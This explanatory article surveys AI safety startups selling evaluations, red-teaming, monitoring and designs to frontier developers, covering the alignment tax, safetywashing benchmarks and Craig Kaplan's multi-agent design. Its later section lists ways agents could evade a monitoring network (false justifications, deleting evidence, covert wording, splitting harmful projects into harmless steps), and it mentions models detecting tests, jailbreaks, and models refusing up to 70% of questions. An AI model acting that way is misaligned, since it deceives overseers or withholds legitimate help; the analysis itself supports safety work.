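# AI safety startups that sell safety designs and services to frontier AI developers

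## What is being sold, and to whom

AI safety startups are small companies, often built around one founder, that sell ways to make AI systems safer or to find out how safe they are. "Safety" here covers both the risk that somebody will use a capable model to do serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a network, and the risk that a model will do something harmful that nobody asked it to do. Most of these companies sell a service or a piece of software, and a few offer only a plan for building AI differently. They most want to sell to the companies that train the most capable general models, because a safeguard inside one of those models protects everyone who uses it, whether directly or through other products.

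### Frontier developers

California defined the term "frontier developer" in Senate Bill 53, which it enacted in September 2025. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting later adjustments as well as the original training run. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue, and has heavier duties under the law.

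There are very few frontier AI developers, though the number varies by source. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five and estimates the computing power each used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, which other sources call xAI. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies, including France's Mistral and three Chinese firms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that tests models, counts twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks.

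The five companies Epoch identifies appear on all three lists, which together include sixteen companies. So a startup that sells to frontier developers has between five and sixteen possible customers, and some of those are poor prospects. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and it is hard to sell safety tools to a company without one.

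### Why the work starts before release and goes on after it

Some capabilities are dangerous enough that developers need to find them before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nine of the twelve developer policies METR reviewed set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add protections. Nine also specify when to test, typically during training, before deployment and after it. For the most dangerous category, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

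Testing before release is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues point out that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Attackers also keep looking for ways around a safeguard once a model is public. Developers therefore monitor their models in use as well. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misbehaviour whenever outside customers have it operate tools, and says this uses significant compute.

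Developers have their own staff for much of this work. An outside firm has to offer something those staff lack, which may be a skill, spare time, or a position outside the company.

### The things on sale

A safety design specifies how to build or train an AI system so that it is safe. The buyer gets only the specification and still has to build or train the system. iQ Company offers a complete safety design.

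A licensed method is narrower. It is a single technique, such as a way of training a model or catching a certain kind of error, that the inventor owns and the developer pays to use. Dolby has long done this in audio, charging television and phone makers for the right to build in its technology. Examples in AI safety are hard to find. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of the testing firm Apollo Research, names a company or tool for every other product described below, but no company that supports itself by selling designs or licences.

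An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester might give the model a practice network to attack, count how many machines it breaks into and compare that number with a threshold the developer set beforehand. Irregular builds security evaluations of this kind for AI models.

Red-teamers try to make a model fail or misbehave, improvising until it does. The nearest older trade is penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Gray Swan works between red-teaming and computer security.

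Goodfire builds interpretability tools, which help researchers find out what happens inside a model. Such a tool might reveal that a model has recognised that it is being tested, even though its answer gives no sign of this.

Runtime monitoring software checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions while the model is in use. In the days of GPT-4, Eric, a former co-founder of the recruiting company RippleMatch, listed ideas for safety businesses, including a product that would take in every response a model gives, show patterns on a dashboard and pass urgent cases to a human. Apollo Research is building monitoring software for AI agents that write code.

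The AI Underwriting Company develops standards and insurance for AI risks. The two go together because an insurer needs a list of precautions before it can decide whom to cover and what to charge.

The categories overlap in practice. A weakness that a red-teamer finds can become an item in an evaluation and then a pattern that a monitor checks for. Testing and design differ more clearly as businesses, since every new model needs new tests and a testing firm can therefore hope for repeat business, while a developer that has bought a design may never need another.

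### System cards and public benefit corporations

Outsiders mostly learn about this work from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes Anthropic's pre-release tests and rates the model's alignment risk (roughly, the danger that it acts against its developer's intentions) as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Willison's blog post *System Card* (2025). The developer writes the card, and so decides how much of an outside tester's work to report.

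System cards now have a legal function too. SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). When a large frontier developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law. These provisions only require developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, so a developer that hired none could apparently comply by saying so. New York amended its own law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, so the same card may soon serve in both states.

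A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Eric recommended the form to founders of safety companies, and Apollo Research announced that it would adopt it on leaving its non-profit sponsorship. The requirement binds directors only loosely. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit named in its charter, but they owe no legal duty to the public that is supposed to benefit. The law accepts their decision if they were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

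Only shareholders, not the public, can sue over the balance, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or seek outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it. A public benefit corporation is therefore not a charity, and the label is not evidence that its product works. But customers can see what purpose the company has put in writing, and directors have legal cover if they turn down profitable work for the sake of that purpose.

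### Three kinds of founder-led company

Companies that describe themselves in much the same language about safety can have quite different customers.

Irregular and Gray Swan sell to frontier developers. Eric thought that these customers wanted red-teaming, evaluations and data labelling (paying people to mark up examples for training) from outsiders at the time, and little else. He expected a small market in which each contract could be large.

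Other companies sell to businesses that use AI, which far outnumber frontier developers. A bank that uses an AI agent will pay for help ensuring that it doesn't leak client records, even if the bank has never thought about catastrophic risk. Examples in Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* include Lucid Computing, whose technology proves where an AI computation ran, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against cyberattacks. Neither product changes how a frontier model behaves. Ralston's investment fund owns a stake in both companies, so he has an interest in the market looking promising.

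People disagree about whether such sales reduce the gravest risks. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that they do in some areas, for example because access controls that a company installs against human intruders would also hinder a future AI system working against its owners. It admits that the case for safety products rests almost entirely on this kind of transfer, and that readers who doubt the transfer should not be persuaded.

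A third group builds its own frontier models and gives safety as the reason for doing so. Anthropic is the established example, and Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is a younger one. These companies supply safety as part of the models they build. They are also potential customers, since Anthropic is on every list of frontier developers above.

Some companies straddle these lines. Apollo Research tests frontier models, but any firm whose programmers use AI agents might buy its monitoring software.

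### From research result to working safeguard

A hypothetical example shows where a startup could earn money. Two researchers discover that signals inside a model reveal when it is about to falsely report that it has finished a task. They build a detector that works on a model anyone can download. At this point they have no customers and rely on a grant or investors' money.

When a startup offers its detector to a frontier developer, the developer cannot value it without seeing how it works, and once it has seen that, it no longer needs to pay. This problem, called the disclosure paradox, applies to every sale of an idea. If the two sides get past it through a patent, a confidentiality agreement or trust, the developer may pay for a pilot.

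The pilot takes work because a detector built for one model must be rebuilt for another. Either the startup's staff do this, which requires access to the internals of the developer's model, or the developer's engineers do. The startup can charge for its staff's time. It could also sell the method outright, or the developer could hire the two researchers instead.

The developer then works out what it would lose by running the detector. Checking every conversation uses computing power that could have served customers, and each false alarm blocks a harmless request. People in the field call such losses the alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer.

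Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how large the tax can be and how far engineering can reduce it. These separate models screen conversations with Claude for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. *Exstill* reports that in Anthropic's own evaluation, an early version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that the added expense and refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

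Anthropic deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and kept working to reduce the computing power they need. Its newer system runs a very light check on all traffic and a heavier one only when the light check flags something. This needs about a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate version. Anthropic first tried the system in shadow deployment, where a safeguard runs on real traffic without acting on what it finds, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to running costs. All these figures come from Anthropic.

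In the two researchers' view, the value of a licence depends on how much the safety design adds to a developer's running costs. A developer facing a 24% rise will resist paying a fee as well. If the rise is only 1%, it has room for a fee, which the parties could set as a lump sum, per model or by volume of use.

Before launch, someone has to test the detector by trying to get past it. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours testing Anthropic's classifiers. A developer can pay an outside firm to do this work, preferably one with no stake in the detector's success. The developer then describes the safeguard in its system card and releases the model.

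After a model is released, someone has to retrain the attack detector for the next model, update it as attackers adapt, and read its alerts. The startup could sell this work as a subscription. Businesses that use the model might separately pay an insurer to cover losses from attacks the detector misses.

Anthropic took its own method through this whole route. Its employees wrote the entire paper on the newer classifiers, so there was no outside inventor to pay for a licence. The one reward the paper mentions is a bounty programme for people who tried to break the system.

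## How small companies present safety as a product

Anthropic built its own classifiers because it already had the researchers, the models and the traffic to test them on. A startup that wants to sell to a company like Anthropic has to give it a reason to pay an outsider.

### The sales arguments

Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, wants to "make safety profitable". He expects customers to accept AI much as passengers accept flying, which feels routine because of decades of safety work. iQ Company similarly says that a complete design would be both safer and more profitable. But public trust in air travel benefits every airline, including those that did least to earn it, so a developer that pays for safety may also increase trust in its competitors.

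Other sellers present safety as a form of security. Large companies already have a security budget and staff who know how to spend it, and Ralston values the cybersecurity industry at $300 billion. In its funding announcement, White Circle, a Paris company that makes runtime monitoring software, lists a SOC 2 certification and compliance with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Purchasing departments ask for these credentials because they concern how a supplier handles data, but they are not evidence that the software catches a misbehaving model.

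The security label also attracts investors. Armadin, whose AI agents look for weaknesses the way hackers would, raised $255.5 million at a valuation above $2.5 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn*. The label fits break-ins and data leaks better than it fits a model that does harm nobody asked for, since that harm may involve no attacker.

A third pitch is that outsiders find what the developer misses. In an interview for *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026), White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, asked why anyone would trust Anthropic to judge the outputs of its own models. He also said that developers have less reason to block abuse before it reaches the model because they charge for the text a model processes even when it refuses a harmful request.

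There is good evidence that outside testers find flaws in AI systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but changed their minds after further analysis. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that the two companies tested each other's models in 2025 and that each found weaknesses in the other's. Because these testers were a government body and rival developers, their success supports outside testing in general but is little evidence about any particular startup.

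Finally, sellers point to the founder's record, which a buyer can look up even when the product is hard to judge. Armadin's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, founded the cybersecurity firm Mandiant and sold it to Google, so he has already succeeded in much the same business. A founder's record is weaker evidence when the new product requires different skills.

### The alignment tax, with numbers

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from a model and spends $60 million running it, which leaves $40 million. The developer then installs a safeguard that raises running costs by 5%, or $3 million. False alarms annoy some customers, and the developer loses $2 million in revenue when they leave or buy less. It now keeps $35 million, so the alignment tax is $5 million a year.

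Now suppose that several hospitals sign up because of the safeguard and bring in $8 million after the cost of serving them. The developer keeps $43 million, $3 million more than it made with no safeguard, so the tax is minus $3 million. If the hospitals would have signed up anyway, the tax is still $5 million. The company selling the safeguard has a strong incentive to assume that they wouldn't have signed up without it.

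This calculation counts only the developer's costs and benefits. A safeguard that costs the company $5 million and prevents $50 million of harm to the public is a net benefit to society, but the company loses money on it. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence.

The hospitals make the tax negative by buying more. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a technical route, in which the properties that make a system safe also help make it capable. Even developers who cared only about capability would then adopt the safe technique. The discussion under the essay adds that the technique must also draw developers away from methods that offer similar gains in capability but none in safety. Otherwise it is ordinary dual-use research and might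 just speed everyone up. One commenter proposes a large synthetic dataset that shows a model correct human values, but concedes that its tax might only be lower than usual, not negative.

*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* compares safety techniques to solar panels, whose cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. It lists ten papers as examples of safety work that improves performance. Judging by their titles, several are about getting better answers from a model, such as by training it on critiques, and a sceptic could call that ordinary product improvement. Another is titled *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (a method of training models on human ratings), which implies that RLHF imposes a tax. Anthropic's classifiers fit the solar comparison better, because Anthropic says it has cut most of their running cost, though they still add some.

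White Circle's pitch depends on the claim that training a model to be safer makes it perform worse. Shilov told Nolan that developers must choose between training safer models and training better-performing ones, and he offers software that avoids the choice by sitting outside the model. A company selling a new design has to argue that developers don't need to choose. Each could be right about a different technique, but the company selling the design must also explain why developers who want capable models haven't already adopted something that would improve theirs. They may not know about it, or changing course may cost too much.

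### What a seller would have to measure

To show that a product makes a model both safer and more valuable, the seller would have to test the same model with and without the product and change nothing else. It would measure safety by counting how often the model causes a specified harm, including when attackers know about the product and adapt to it. It would measure value by recording how well the model does customers' work, how many harmless requests it refuses, how much each answer costs, and how long each answer takes.

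The developer would also need to know whether customers pay more for the safer version. It could offer that version to a random half of its customers and compare sales between the two groups. It would also have to consider what the same money and computing power could have earned if spent on ordinary improvements. If those would have earned more, the safeguard still has a net cost.

Avoiding errors and being useful both matter, because a product can do very well on one by failing the other. When OpenAI tested Claude models for false statements in 2025, the models avoided errors by refusing to answer up to 70% of the time, which sharply limited their usefulness, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed that the tests were artificial and might not reflect everyday use.

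### Safetywashing

A seller can also get a good safety score from a model that is merely more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title word as presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety, and examines how many popular safety benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) would allow this.

The researchers started with the results of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which came to about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure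 means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The general ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every scale arranged so that a higher score means a safer model.

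| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
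| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track general capability. A developer could raise its score on TruthfulQA by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. The bigger model would probably also know more that could help someone build a weapon.

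The choice of measure can change a safety result. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right more often. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a 20.1% correlation. A seller who uses the Brier score can present a more knowledgeable model as one that is more honest about its limits. Large companies make such choices too. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting as a safety result one part of a bias benchmark that has a 76.8% correlation with capability.

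A property can be important even if the correlation is high. People want truthful models, for example, and TruthfulQA may well measure something they want. But a high correlation suggests that the next model would have improved anyway, so a product that claims credit for the improvement may have contributed little. A benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good either.

These figures come from models available by mid-2024, and Ren and colleagues advise developers to repeat the analysis as training methods change. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that models recognise tests more often than before. A more capable model might therefore score better on safety because it is better at recognising tests, and correlations can't show whether this is the reason.

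A buyer can still use the method. Suppose a startup reports that a developer's new model, trained with the startup's technique, scores 84% on an honesty benchmark, up from 70% for the previous model. The buyer collects scores for a few dozen other models and finds that honesty on this benchmark rises steadily with capability. Models about as capable as the new one typically score 82%. The technique therefore explains about two of the fourteen points, and that gain could be due to chance. If the startup disagrees, it can train the same model with and without the technique and show the difference.

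Monitoring software leaves the model unchanged, so the buyer should examine the monitor instead. Many monitors are themselves language models, so it is useful to check whether an ordinary model with a short prompt catches as much. In May 2025, White Circle published CircleGuardBench, a benchmark for such monitors. Before relying on its rankings, a buyer could check whether they merely reflect the monitors' general capability.

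### Finding a flaw as a credential

A startup with little track record can attract attention by getting past a famous company's defences. In late 2024 Shilov, an engineer, found a single prompt that bypassed the safety filters of every leading model. His post about it spread widely, and Anthropic invited him to test its models privately. White Circle uses this story in its announcement to introduce itself. The company raised $11 million in May 2026 from backers who include employees of frontier developers.

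White Circle had a staff of 20 at the time, almost all engineers. Its software applies rules that each client sets and can block or flag requests. The company cites demand from "AI providers", but the customers it describes are businesses that use AI, including the software-building service Lovable and two large digital banks. It also reports processing more than a billion requests, a figure that measures use but not how many attacks the software caught or missed.

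White Circle's KillBench study tested other companies' models, not White Circle's own product. In more than a million experiments, 15 models had to choose which of two fictional people would die. White Circle reports that the choices varied with nationality, religion and brand of phone. An investor praised the study when the funding was announced.

Cathedral was already well funded when it became known for a break-in. *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a company that builds offensive and defensive AI tools for the American military. Its founders came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative.

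In early October 2026 Cathedral reported through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, that it had got into the developer's internal systems. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers had spent several days trying Anthropic's own software before turning to products from other suppliers. AI agents then found a way in within twelve hours. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

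The two companies disagree about how serious this was. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and had no access to source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

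Outside experts didn't fully support either side. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. Security researchers cited in TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* saw a basic failure to manage third-party software rather than a sophisticated AI attack.

About a month later, OpenAI announced a partnership with Cathedral. The startup's researchers will work beside OpenAI's staff and use its models to find weaknesses and test protections, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. The article does not give a price or attribute the partnership to the Anthropic episode.

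Feats like these prove that a system had an unfixed flaw and that the finder had the skill or persistence to discover it. This evidence is quite relevant for Cathedral, since OpenAI has hired it mainly to find more flaws. But one success doesn't show how often the company succeeds, because firms rarely publicise their failed attempts.

The feat is much weaker evidence for a defensive product, because an attacker needs only one opening, while a defender has to cover all of them without getting in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* argues that reporting a vulnerability protects nobody until someone works out which systems are at risk, writes a fix and puts it into use. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells models for that later work, but defenders do need to take those steps.

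A buyer of a monitor such as White Circle's needs to know what share of unfamiliar attacks it catches and what share of harmless requests it flags by mistake. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If a million requests include 100 attacks, a monitor that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will stop 99 attacks and flag nearly 10,000 harmless requests. Buyers can't infer either rate from Shilov's discovery in 2024.

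### Safe Superintelligence and the founder's name

Safe Superintelligence promises on its website "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual work. In their founding statement, quoted in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024), Sutskever and his co-founders promised to avoid the distraction of product cycles and to insulate the business from short-term commercial pressure, but they didn't explain how it would earn money.

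Two years later, Safe Superintelligence still sold nothing. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum in the company, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture*. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's estimate of $8 billion in total funding and gives a reported valuation of $32 billion. Safe Superintelligence expects the new money to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

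It is an extreme example of a wider pattern. Singh, again citing The Economist, counts 29 new research labs that together raised $23 billion over two years, and fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. Investors in such companies bet on people and ideas long before there is a product to judge.

Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) attributes the valuation to Sutskever's name and notes that the company had given no public demonstration. His record is exceptional, but the achievements Nvidia listed when it announced the deal, from the image-recognition system AlexNet to OpenAI's GPT and reasoning models, are advances in AI capabilities. He also jointly led a safety team at OpenAI. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of reputation. They use the term "safety by association" for treating work as safety research because a well-known safety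 researcher did it. Their correlation test can't be applied here because it needs a model to score.

Nvidia said it invested in Safe Superintelligence after unusual access to the company's closely guarded research, so at least one investor had more than the company's reputation to judge by. But Nvidia also sells chips. Safe Superintelligence had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, and the deal gives it access to Nvidia's next generation. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to invest whether or not the research makes AI safer.

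## Offering a complete design: iQ Company and comparable ventures

Safe Superintelligence keeps its research secret and intends to build the system itself. iQ Company, a consulting firm that Craig Kaplan founded in 1993, publishes the outline of its design and hopes larger companies will build it.

Kaplan studied at Carnegie Mellon under Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and then worked on software quality at IBM. He explained his motives in a 2025 interview on the Smart Business Revolution podcast, *Designing Safer, More Transparent AI Systems With Dr. Craig Kaplan*. He argued that companies and countries compete too hard for a pause to hold, so somebody has to find a safer way to build AI that doesn't require anyone to slow down.

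### How the design works

In *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence*, Kaplan (2024) proposes a network in which people and AI agents work on the same problems. AI agents are models that can take actions as well as answer questions. They can be ordinary language models, and nobody needs to understand what happens inside them.

The agents and people exchange goals and proposals through a shared symbolic layer. In symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1980s, programmers wrote explicit rules that people could read. Kaplan wants the exchanges between agents to be just as readable, but accepts that each agent's internal workings won't be.

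Suppose a hospital asks such a network to shorten its waiting times. One agent divides the problem into smaller goals. Another finds that missed appointments cause many of the delays and proposes removing patients who miss two. The proposal appears in the shared record before anyone acts on it. A nurse on the network objects that many of these patients have dementia. A rule against denying care blocks the proposal, and the agents look for another solution. Auditors can later read the whole exchange.

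The network's values come from its participants. Each person would train an agent with their own expertise and ethics, and everyone would have a vote on how the system should behave. Kaplan says iQ Company has developed many ways to settle conflicts between values, but for details he refers readers to abstracts of more than 1,800 pages of inventions and design disclosures.

He expects superintelligence to emerge from the combined work of the network, without anyone training a more powerful model. He writes that the design "solves" the problems of opaque models and of designing for safety, but says only that it "helps solve" alignment. He concedes that the system's values could change as it develops.

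### Prevention and testing

Kaplan's main argument comes from software quality, the subject of a book he published in 1995. Citing IBM's research, he argues that preventing a fault at the design stage costs less than removing it later. AI developers instead train a model on a vast amount of text, without knowing where it stores what it learns, and then look for bad behaviour. Kaplan compares this to whack-a-mole. For example, a developer trains a model to refuse questions about bioweapons, and then somebody asks for the same details for a science fiction story.

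Other researchers share Kaplan's dissatisfaction. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the usual approach to having to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe for humanity. He wants AI to become more like aviation and nuclear power, with systems that are safe by construction. This supports Kaplan's aim, but any particular design still has to achieve it.

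The comparison with ordinary software has a weakness, because engineers can write down exactly what a payroll program should do, but nobody has an equally exact description of safe behaviour for a general AI system. iQ Company's plan also uses language models as its components. If one of them answers the science fiction question, some check in the network has to detect what is wrong with the answer. Anthropic's classifiers already do this for a single model, and in Anthropic's own tests they stopped most jailbreaks even though they were added after training.

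Kaplan would still use tests to confirm that the design is safe, but he is right that they aren't enough on their own. As Singh notes, tests can reveal failures but can't prove that no serious ones remain. That limit also applies to a network of agents.

### The offer and its takers

iQ Company's *Consulting* page offers the basic designs free to anyone working on AI safety, and points to ten free white papers. The company charges for consulting, which it limits to "a select group of organizations" that care about safety as well as profit and speed. It publishes no prices.

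iQ Company's *AI & AGI Patents Pending* page lists ten international patent applications on AI, all of them pending, which means that the company can't yet use them to stop anyone from copying the ideas. Several concern safety and human values. One covers online advertising for superintelligence, and another describes how to give such systems self-awareness and more autonomy, which many safety researchers would regard as a new risk. The company's granted patents are older and mostly cover forecasting and online forums.

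In the Smart Business Revolution interview, John Corcoran asked Kaplan whether he had seen any sign that a big developer had adopted his designs. Kaplan replied that "it's tough to know" because companies' unreleased work is a year or two ahead of what the public sees. He was encouraged that the industry was moving towards AI agents, though he didn't think this was necessarily because of him. He said a company with a whole community of agents would be about two-thirds of the way to his proposal.

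Kaplan's candid answer leaves iQ Company without a confirmed adopter. The company names the US Coast Guard, the US Air Force, Schwab and Nasdaq among the users of its earlier products, but no frontier developer. Adoption is harder to detect because the designs are free, so a developer could use them without telling anyone. The spread of agents is weak evidence of Kaplan's influence, because companies have a commercial reason to make models that can do more work. They would still need the remaining third from him, which includes safe rules for how agents interact.

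### Watching the messages between opaque agents

A record of what agents propose and do is useful because investigators could trace a harmful act to the agent that suggested it. The system could also hold back risky actions until somebody approves them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that monitoring and access control can limit the harm even if a model is misaligned. DeepMind combines these measures with efforts to align the model itself, whereas Kaplan's design puts far more weight on interactions between agents.

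An agent can give a false reason for what it does. It might propose deleting files to save space when deleting them would destroy evidence of an earlier mistake. Two agents might also pass information in wording that looks innocent to everyone else. A rule that judges each action separately could approve a harmful project because each step is harmless by itself, for example if one agent orders a chemical, another books a laboratory and a third asks about a technique. The record is also incomplete if an agent communicates outside the network.

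Kaplan answers that people are opaque to one another too. Society has laws about conduct and doesn't inspect anyone's brain, yet most people live together safely. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but laws work partly because people have roughly similar abilities, fear punishment and can't copy themselves. These things may not be true of AI agents. Courts also usually act after the harm, which would be too late for the disasters that worry Kaplan.

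He accepts that agents will eventually think too fast for people to follow, and says that other agents would then have to watch them. This is hard to reconcile with his objection that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles, leaves AI to police AI. He also objects that a few people in Silicon Valley choose the principles for eight billion others.

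Kaplan's best reply is in *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague. He agrees that people may be unable to control something far more intelligent than themselves, but thinks that how they design it will influence its behavior. In his proposed network, millions of agents with different people's values would check one another, so no single model or company would decide what is acceptable. He argues that a community of agents whose actions everyone can inspect would be safer than the ever larger, opaque models that developers are already building.

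This is a reasonable argument for his design over a single unmonitored model, but it depends on real differences between the agents. If a million personalised agents all run on the same underlying model, they may share its blind spots even though their owners disagree about politics and religion. An agent checking another could then miss the mistakes the other makes.

### Taking values from everyone

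Like Kaplan, Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, wants people inside the system. He argues in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. But a developer can consult the public without changing how its models work. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes how OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project piloted "alignment assemblies", which gather public views on AI.

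The voting system would have to stop one person from registering thousands of agents and give minorities protections that the majority could not vote away. An agent that learns from someone's online behaviour may also pick up habits that the person regrets.

Even a fair vote determines only the system's initial values. Kaplan told Corcoran that AI systems could override human values at some point, but asked why they would, and compared them to children who absorb what their parents show them. Whether AI systems acquire values in a similar way is one of the main open questions in alignment, so he assumes much of what he needs to show.

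### Whether the group always wins

Kaplan writes that the network "will always remain more powerful and intelligent than any of its components". A year later, he told Corcoran that the group wins "unless you really mess up" the coordination. This weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test, because a defender of the design can blame poor coordination whenever a group loses.

A calculation shows why the stronger version is wrong as a general rule. Three members answer a question with two options, and the group goes with the majority.

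| Members of the group | Best member is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three members, each right 70% of the time, with independent errors | 70% | 78.4% |
| Three identical copies, each right 70% of the time, with the same errors | 70% | 70% |
| One member right 90% of the time and two right 60%, with independent errors | 90% | 79.2% |

The first group does better than any of its members because when one member is wrong, the other two often outvote it. The copies gain nothing by voting. In the last group, the two weaker members sometimes outvote the expert when the expert is right. The group could avoid this by deferring to the expert, but only if it can tell who the expert is, which may be as hard as answering the question.

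The members of Kaplan's network could divide up the work and correct one another without having to vote on every answer, which can produce results that no member could reach alone. His example of a million copies of the smartest AI working with a million people has some of that potential, since the people might know things that the copies don't. But a bigger group costs more to run. If one agent completes a task for ten cents, a thousand agents each doing a similar amount of work cost $100. Kaplan bases his claim that his approach is the most profitable mainly on reaching the market first with a more powerful system, and he says little about this running cost.

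The broader idea of collective superintelligence among AI agents is also disputed. A scientist's blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), treats the expected breakthrough as a story that suits the AI industry, and its title suggests that groups can be stupid as well as clever.

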